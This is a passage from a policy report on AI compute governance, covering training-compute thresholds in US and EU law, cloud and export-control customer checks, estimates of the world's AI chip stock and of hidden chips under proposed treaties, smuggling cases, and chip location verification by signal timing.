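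An auditor can check the compute total against the chip-hours used. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run. Dividing the compute total by that time gives roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, which is a believable speed. A developer who lied about the number of tokens would therefore also have to falsify its records of chip use. If the developer rents its chips, a cloud company has a second copy of those records.

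### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should. As companies build bigger clusters, more models cross it, including some that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

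Meanwhile, better algorithms let models reach the capabilities that worried legislators with less compute than the legal threshold. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At the ends of the range, the same drop would take about 17 months or nearly four years, which makes it hard to decide how often to revise a law.

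Newer work suggests that algorithmic progress has no single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from those years in small experiments. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, while the earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. If this holds for future advances, a threshold at the frontier will become outdated faster than one low enough to cover small runs, which slightly favors the draft treaty's low limits.

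These estimates mostly concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The simple formula does not fit this stage well, because the model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, not six. A developer can still count the total, but an outsider can no longer infer it from the sizes of the model and its training text. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A finished model can also do better without more training by spending longer on each question, and a training threshold does not capture that gain.

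Training on another model's answers is the hardest case for size limits. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly generated with its R1 model, to further train several smaller models. The version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. This step gave the model much of its reasoning ability, but if the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took under 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. That figure excludes the small model's earlier training.

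The AI Act counts compute spent on generating training data as well as on fine-tuning. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The DeepSeek example would have fallen far below that threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost a few thousand dollars even with several passes through the data.

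### Keeping the number useful

One way to keep a compute threshold current is to revise it. The European Commission can change its figure without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must advise every year from 2027 on whether the definitions are out of date, but the legislature has to change them. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

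A moving threshold makes sense if a regulator wants to study the newest models. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous, it remains dangerous after someone else trains one with 10²⁸, even though the threshold would no longer cover it.

Regulators could also test what models can do. The AI Act lets the Commission impose the same duties on a model below 10²⁵ FLOP based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users. Tests measure capabilities more directly than compute does, but they require a trained model, which may already have been stolen or put to use inside the company by the time it is tested. This is a good reason to keep the compute threshold as a first filter, so that regulators know in advance which models to test, and to base the stricter duties on the test results.

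The remaining option is to limit chips instead of runs, as the 2023 order did in part and the draft treaty would do. Such a rule covers a cluster of a given size whether it is used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or generating data for another model, so nobody has to decide what counts as training. But better algorithms still make it possible to do more with the same cluster, and the owner of the chips is often not the company that uses them.

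### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using that separation. Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in some cases. Cloud companies could have similar duties for AI. They would protect their customers' models against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers report to the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

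Cloud companies already have much of the information this requires. They know who pays and for how many chips because they bill their customers, and they can see basic data on how heavily the hardware is being used. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate its total compute without reading the customer's code. It would not reveal what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. A customer might also disguise training as something else, and they list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

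The arrangement is weakest for leading developers that own their data centres, because the intermediary and the customer are the same firm. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to these companies as well, which closes the legal loophole, but each company would then verify itself, so an outside auditor has to check independently. The scheme also needs several governments to join, because customers can rent computing power abroad.

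In January 2024 the Commerce Department, acting partly on Executive Order 14110, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include above a high threshold. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Customer checks later returned through export controls, but for a different purpose.

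### Customer checks in export controls

For years, American export law had a gap for rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a data centre abroad could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping them required a licence.

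The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was meant to apply worldwide. It measured orders in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 TPP. In most countries, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a separate exception for close allies required the government to receive the buyer's written assurances before any shipment above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s). The rule also restricted the export of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*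 (2025) advises cloud companies, in certain cases, to ask customers whether they intend to send a trained model abroad.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The formal repeal did not come until November 2026. The rule set out detailed numbers but provides no evidence of how companies would have behaved under them.

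In January 2026 the government loosened its controls on China and attached conditions to the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for chips of the Nvidia H200's class, those with less than 21,000 TPP and limited memory speed. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

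- the total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau is at most half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that no military or blacklisted user gets remote access;
- the exporter has listed the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country.

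The laboratory must have no stake in the deal. It checks that the chips are no faster than the licence states, and it can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. No other condition requires an independent party to examine anything physical, and this test happens while the chips are still in the United States. After that, the exporter relies on the buyer's description of its own procedures, which a buyer intending to break the rules could write convincingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to confirm certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule gives it no new means of looking inside a Chinese data centre.

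A draft export rule from March 2026 would have increased scrutiny with the size of the order. According to *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a trade-press story, buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Medium-sized projects would need permission before applying for a licence and might have to accept American inspectors on site. Another tier covered clusters of around 200,000 chips. Commerce described the draft only as an internal discussion. The inspections would have made the scheme considerably stronger than the January conditions, though a limit set as a number of chips allows more computing power with each faster generation.

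On 19 November 2026, the government closed much of the gap for rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres, foundries and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States, because an operator that later begins to serve such companies above the limit needs its own licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

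At the speed in the earlier example, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese company that kept within the limit could train a model of roughly the size at which EU duties begin. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share work, so a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it. Training one model across those ten sites would be slow and awkward, but the company could run experiments or generate data on them without that difficulty.

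The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

| Rule | Size limit | Equivalent in H100s | Status in December 2026 |
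|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | 20,000 for two weeks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | 20,000 for almost five months | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | 20,000 for almost five months | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP in training; clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | About 50,000 for the cluster limit | Revoked January 2025 |
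| AI Diffusion Rule | 253 million TPP for advance assurances | About 16,000 | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million TPP for some foreign customers | About 760 | In force, open for comment |

### From reporting to limits

The numbers in the table differ so much because they serve different purposes, and none of them would suit a pause or a treaty without changes. But they show that a regulator can write a size limit in units that companies know how to calculate, and can aim it at a few large firms without involving ordinary computer users.

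Under California's SB 53, a developer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish documents and report incidents. This costs little compared with the training run, so the developer has no strong reason to hide the run or keep it just below the threshold. If the same threshold decided whether the company could train the model at all, it would have a much stronger reason to report falsely. Good compliance with SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that developers would comply with a ban. Export controls are a better guide because they withhold something buyers badly want, and people have smuggled chips to get around them.

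These laws also provide little experience with checking developers. Moses points out that California has created a voluntary system of approved auditors but does not require any developer to accept an audit. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown. The domestic pacing plan depends on such auditors from its first day.

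The rules also haven't lasted long, and even the state laws may not survive in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that would override some of them for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An agreement meant to slow AI for a decade would need much steadier support than any American compute rule has had.

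On 7 December 2026, California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would go well beyond reporting. It would limit the share of compute that a company may use for AI research, set a minimum for safety and security, and make companies wait before they use a new model for research. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the bill, adds that the government could change the limits over time. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but would have rejected a similar one a year earlier for fear that the state would carry it out badly. To enforce the research limit, California would need to know how each company divides its compute, which it could not learn from the total compute used in each training run.

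## What estimates show about finding and counting the world's AI chips

American and European regulators can apply their rules without knowing how many AI chips exist, because they start from companies already under their authority. But before a government can trust a limit on a rival's declared data centres, it needs a fair idea of how many chips the rival has in total. No government has published such a count. The available evidence consists of public estimates, built mostly from company accounts, and some modelling of how many chips a determined state could hide.

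### Making a first inventory

A search would begin at the factories. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few plants make them, so inspectors would use production records to work out how many chips they need to find, and sales records to identify who received them. In the search that Astral Codex Ten describes for Plan A, investigators find most of the chips in data centres too big to hide and trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC.

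Outsiders cannot see those records, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue. It divides revenue among chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many chips were sold. Nvidia's computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. In a crude calculation using a single average price, that equals 3.4 million chips at $30,000 each, or 2.6 million at $40,000. Nvidia's statements about shipments narrow the range, but for most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper end is still about twice the lower end.

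A government with legal power over the manufacturers could do much better than the public estimates by demanding shipping lists and serial numbers, but its records would still have gaps. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a seller records revenue when it delivers to the immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start work in a data centre. The public estimates also leave out unsold stock, smuggled chips and smaller manufacturers, and they still count chips that have worn out. A government inventory would have to account for all of these.

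Analysts can estimate roughly how many chips a large site holds from its power supply, which provides an independent check. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because cooling, networking and other equipment also need power. One of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Where analysts don't know the power supply, they can estimate it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but this estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run. The method also works only for sites that somebody has noticed. Data centres below about 100 megawatts often don't appear in the news or in existing databases, and 100 megawatts is enough for more than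 60,000 H100-equivalents.

Most of the inventory would have to come from owners' declarations, which inspectors would check against sellers' records and then through site visits. If the records show 50,000 chips going to a company that declares 40,000, the company may have resold, scrapped or hidden some. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that a person still has to decide whether such an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. A stock of tens of millions of chips would produce a great many anomalies, nearly all of them innocent.

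### The world's stock and its owners

Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That implies about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled that year. More recently, Epoch AI put growth in capacity at 2.6 times a year. Extrapolating that rate through 2026 gives a current total of around 50 million. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

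The world's AI computing power grows 2.6 times a year, so about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. This helps inspectors because the paperwork for most of it is recent, but it also means that any list of chips goes out of date quickly. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and register their clusters, and at this rate the world's stock would grow by more than a third in that time. Inspectors would need to be in the factories from the first day, or a large number of new chips would go missing while they listed the old ones.

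Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Auditors could therefore cover most of the stock by dealing with those five. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, was spread among Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers, AI developers and a large group of buyers whom the public data do not identify. Most of the effort in a search would go to finding these chips.

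It is harder to establish where chips are than who owns them, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. In 2025 OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of global AI computing power and China 15%. Smuggling makes China's share one of the least certain, although it is the one the US government would most want to know.

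Single sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the 700,000 at New Carlisle would have been only about 2% of the world's stock in mid-2026. A few companies own most of the chips but keep them at many sites.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The public map of such sites covers only a minority of the stock. Both can be true because owners can declare data centres that outside analysts haven't found. But declarations would cover the full 99% only if owners told the truth, or if sales records were good enough to expose those who didn't.

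### Plan A's missing 1.5%

Even if a search located 98.5% of existing chips, as Plan A predicts, the missing 1.5% would have been 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the scenario, the stock reaches about 200 million by the start of 2029, when 1.5% would be 3 million. To reach that size, the stock would have to slightly more than double each year.

The plan models a secret project in which China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, assuming that China diverts them competently and the United States carries out the plan competently. It estimates that the project would acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the 2029 stock, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The range is an 80% interval, so by the plan's own estimate there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies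 outside it. The 98.5% figure is near the pessimistic end of the range.

These figures come from models, because nobody has tried to find all of a country's AI chips and then learned how many the search missed. The estimate rests on judgements about how well two governments would perform tasks that neither has attempted on this scale. The most important judgement for the count is how many chips would disappear before it begins. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, but they would have to find a chip that left the records a year earlier by other means. Public discussion of a coming deal would also warn anyone who wanted to hide chips.

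To show that they had found 98.5% of the chips, inspectors would have to know the total to within about 1.5%. The public estimates are far less accurate than that, so inspectors would learn almost nothing about how many chips were missing by subtracting the number found from the estimated total. Only the manufacturers' complete records could provide an accurate enough total. For chips made in China, the United States would have to rely on records held by China, the country it suspected.

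*AI 2040* estimates that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, mainly because it would have far less compute than open AI research. In the branch of the story where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open research has roughly 100 million, or 200 times as many. If progress depends mostly on compute, the secret project falls far behind. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* argued that most chips probably fail after about five years, so a project lasting a decade would also have to keep finding replacements. That lifetime is disputed, but if it is right, the project would take longer than estimated, if anything.

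Algorithms matter more to this part of the estimate than the number of missing chips. The highest figure in the estimated range is 14 times the lowest. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as the draft treaty assumes, better algorithms would make up that difference in about two and a half years. Plan A tries to hold back such progress, and it gives little weight to the possibility of a small group discovering a method that needs far less compute. A reader who agreed with Plan A on this argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Critics expect the opposite. The experiments on past innovations lend some support to Plan A's view, but they cannot rule out one exceptional discovery, which would greatly shorten the decade.

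The scenario puts the secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might value the deal simply because it slows the United States. China could then sign, keep a secret project going and benefit even if the project never caught up. This seems right, although a government would also have to weigh the consequences of being caught.

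Hidden chips would give their owner a greater advantage under a halt than under Plan A, as a Plan A author argued in reply to a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little while open projects with vastly more compute kept advancing, but if everyone else had stopped, ten years of slow progress might put it ahead. The proposal's defender put the probability that espionage would expose such a project above 70%, and thought the project would have no robot factories or large data centres to seize afterwards. Even if both claims are true, the treaty can tolerate fewer missing chips than Plan A can.

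### Choosing a cluster size

That difference helps explain why the treaty sets its limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents. Plan A can succeed if inspectors find nearly all the compute, even if they don't know where the last percent is. Under the treaty, a government could find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents and still have thousands of smaller clusters to look for.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 because few individuals own that much hardware and because a smaller cluster could hardly reach the training ceiling. Both reasons weaken as the limit rises. The table assumes about $31,000 a chip, the power use at New Carlisle, and chips running at half their peak 8-bit speed.

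| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Cost of chips in 2025 | Power drawn | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 25 kilowatts | 2 years |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 160 kilowatts | 4 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.6 megawatts | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 16 megawatts | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 160 megawatts | 3 hours |

With a limit of 1,000 chips, only organisations that had spent tens of millions of dollars would have to register, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit. But an unregistered cluster could pass the treaty's training ceiling in under two weeks, so the size limit would do almost nothing to enforce that ceiling. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP more or less requires a size limit in the tens of chips.

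Koopmanschap and Barten objected that governments may be unable to find clusters so small. Twenty-five kilowatts is about what twenty American homes use on average, so neither satellite images nor a grid connection would reveal such a cluster. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, declarations and informants. A low limit also burdens university laboratories, hospitals and small companies that own two or three servers and could not train anything near the frontier. Under the treaty, they might have to move those servers into someone else's building.

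The limit would also cover smaller owners over time. Seven of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, already exceed it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing power falls about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035, when plenty of individuals could afford it. The treaty's restrictions on chip research and production would slow the fall, perhaps by a lot. Still, the argument that almost no private person owns 16 H100s is based on 2025 conditions and would need to be rechecked every few years.

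A tiered rule would ease some of this. Owners of small clusters could declare their chips and keep them where they are, while inspections and compulsory moves would start at a few hundred or a thousand H100-equivalents. Small violations would be easier than under the draft, but the register would still exist, and inspectors could focus on the sites that hold most of the compute.

### Home computers and scattered training

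Neither plan counts phones or home computers at first. Plan A exempts them based on an estimate that one frontier training run would need 5–10% of all the phones and home computers in the world. These machines would be much less useful than their combined speed suggests, because each has little memory and the links between them are slow. This estimate also comes from a model, and it depends most on how much of their nominal speed the machines would lose to waiting for one another. No one has tried a training run like this on consumer hardware.

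Developers have trained models on AI chips spread across several locations. The largest such run to date reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is a comfortable margin for Plan A, but less so for the treaty. The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 0.1% of that is 5 × 10²³. A run of that size would be fifty times the size at which the treaty requires approval and half the size at which it bans training. Scattered training is already within the range the treaty is meant to control, which is why its definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that work on one job.

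Plan A would reconsider the exemption if production of consumer hardware were set to double, because one actor might then be able to collect enough devices without attracting attention. On current trends, production would double in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Plan A suggests that governments could then cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax on new devices. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, and no cap would be needed. Neither option would require anyone to get a licence for a laptop or give up an old one.

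A change in technology could raise the question sooner. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities instead of digital arithmetic, to spread from about 2030 to 2035. It might eventually run a model like today's best on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a household light bulb. This is speculative, and running a trained model takes far less computation than training one. But a register of data-centre chips would miss such devices, and H100-equivalents would be a poor measure of them.

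## What field use of chip-location checks shows

A register of AI chips can go out of date once inspectors finish it, because owners can resell chips, move them or report them broken. Somebody therefore has to keep checking where the chips are. Location verification, the use of technical checks to establish a chip's physical location, is closer to wide use than any other part of compute monitoring and control (CMC). Nvidia's software for it covers more than 100,000 chips, and Congress is considering a law that could require such checks for exports. The pressure for these checks comes from smuggling, since American export controls have relied mostly on documents, which smugglers have become good at faking.

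### How smugglers got past the paperwork

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tells Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that two features of the chip trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories elsewhere make them, so American police have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone an opportunity to lie about the destination.

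A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, describes the deceptions used to smuggle chips. Singapore's police arrested nine people in February 2025 over servers whose declared user was a shell company. In a case from December 2025, warehouse workers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and declared them as adapters. That scheme involved at least $160 million worth of chips, and one defendant has pleaded guilty. In the largest case, from March 2026, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the indictment, they deceived compliance auditors with fabricated documents and dummy servers. If the allegation is true, even an inspection failed to detect the diversion, because the auditors checked that servers were present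 but not which chips were inside.

Buyers can also deceive factories. TSMC made nearly three million components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and passed them to Huawei, which is under American sanctions. Both international plans depend on tracking new chips from the factory onward. The Sophgo case suggests that inspectors at a factory would have to find out whose designs it is making, as well as count what it ships.

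Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips taken into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, uses an estimate of 140,000 for 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Such estimates come from statistical models, because investigators can count only the chips in schemes they have discovered. Feldgoise points out that the true total would be twice the known one if half of all smuggling were undiscovered, and ten times if 90% were.

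A single prosecution can also change the known total considerably. In another case from March 2026, the defendants tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. With eight chips each, they would contain almost 90,000 chips, a fifth of the estimate for the two years.

If the average smuggled chip was about as fast as an H100, smugglers moved more computing power in two years than the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A's search would have missed at the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to the plan, because China would be helping with the search and might declare many of the chips that American investigators have lost track of. But it gives some idea of how many chips people can hide when they have a strong reason to.

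Some of the trade shows up in ordinary records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips. American officials were already looking into that importer. The Select Committee complains that investigations usually begin after the chips have gone, and that the penalties are small compared with the profits. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarises an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in the packaging of selected servers, and sometimes in the servers themselves. This more direct method can expose a particular smuggling ring, but officials have to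 suspect the shipment first, and a smuggler who finds the device can throw it away.

### Timing a reply

A chip could instead report on itself for as long as it works. The usual proposal measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
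2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from that key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
5. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

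Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spends at most 5 travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

The owner of a chip can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never closer. Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Singapore. If the chip replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. It is therefore not in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because much of Malaysia and Indonesia is also within 1,000 km. Replies to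 several servers narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance set by each reply.

The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. Ordinary internet connections often take longer than the distance requires, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way delays the signal. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also counts, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. *AI Compute Governance*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, records a test from one place in British Columbia in which replies from one cloud company's servers came back several times faster than replies from another's. A verifier would therefore need servers close to the data centres, with good connections to them, or many honest owners would fail the test.

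CSET estimates that timing checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, given suitable servers, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that far and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building. Someone could move chips from an approved data centre to an unapproved one in the same city, and the timing might not change noticeably.

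*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors timing over satellite positioning, which is much more precise but easier to fake. IAPS estimates that a timing system using only software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The timing may be hard to fake, but the chip's identity is less secure. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. They could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply on time on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose to recognise each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A real register would contain hundreds of thousands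 of chips, which are much harder to tell apart than a few, so the result justifies only a larger trial.

A smuggler's simpler option is to leave the chip disconnected from the verifier's servers. The verifier then knows that the chip isn't responding, but not whether it is broken, in storage or in use in another country. A missing response is useful evidence only if the rules require owners to explain it.

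### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared timing with other ways to check a chip's location. It covered five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timing and methods that infer a chip's place from the networks it connects to. The study's criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

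Only physical inspections and timing currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is less strict, and includes video checks among the methods the government could introduce within about a year. Video spares inspectors the trip, but the chips' owner does the filming, and the Super Micro indictment describes people who were prepared to stage an inspection.

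CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. This strongly supports ranking timing first, but the result depends on CSET's assumptions about how smugglers behave, which no government has yet tested with a real system. CSET recommends timing checks with a small number of physical inspections. Inspections are still useful because inspectors can visit the owners of silent or suspicious chips and examine the hardware, which a timing check cannot do.

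Location checks would help enforcement mainly by providing better leads. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies and some visits abroad. If chips sold to a dozen apparently unrelated buyers all stopped responding, and sales records showed that the same reseller had supplied them, investigators would know whom to question, perhaps while other shipments were still on their way. Location checks would also force smugglers to spend money on avoiding them. Feldgoise expects this to deter some smuggling but says that nobody can know how much. CSET does not expect enforcement to stop smuggling completely and would judge a system by whether it disrupts the large rings. A treaty meant to prevent any secret project would need a stricter standard.

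### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Before the release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story, described an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in, using signal delays. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia combines these data with delay measurements to estimate location. The software is free, and Nvidia has marketed it mainly as a tool for managing large numbers of chips.

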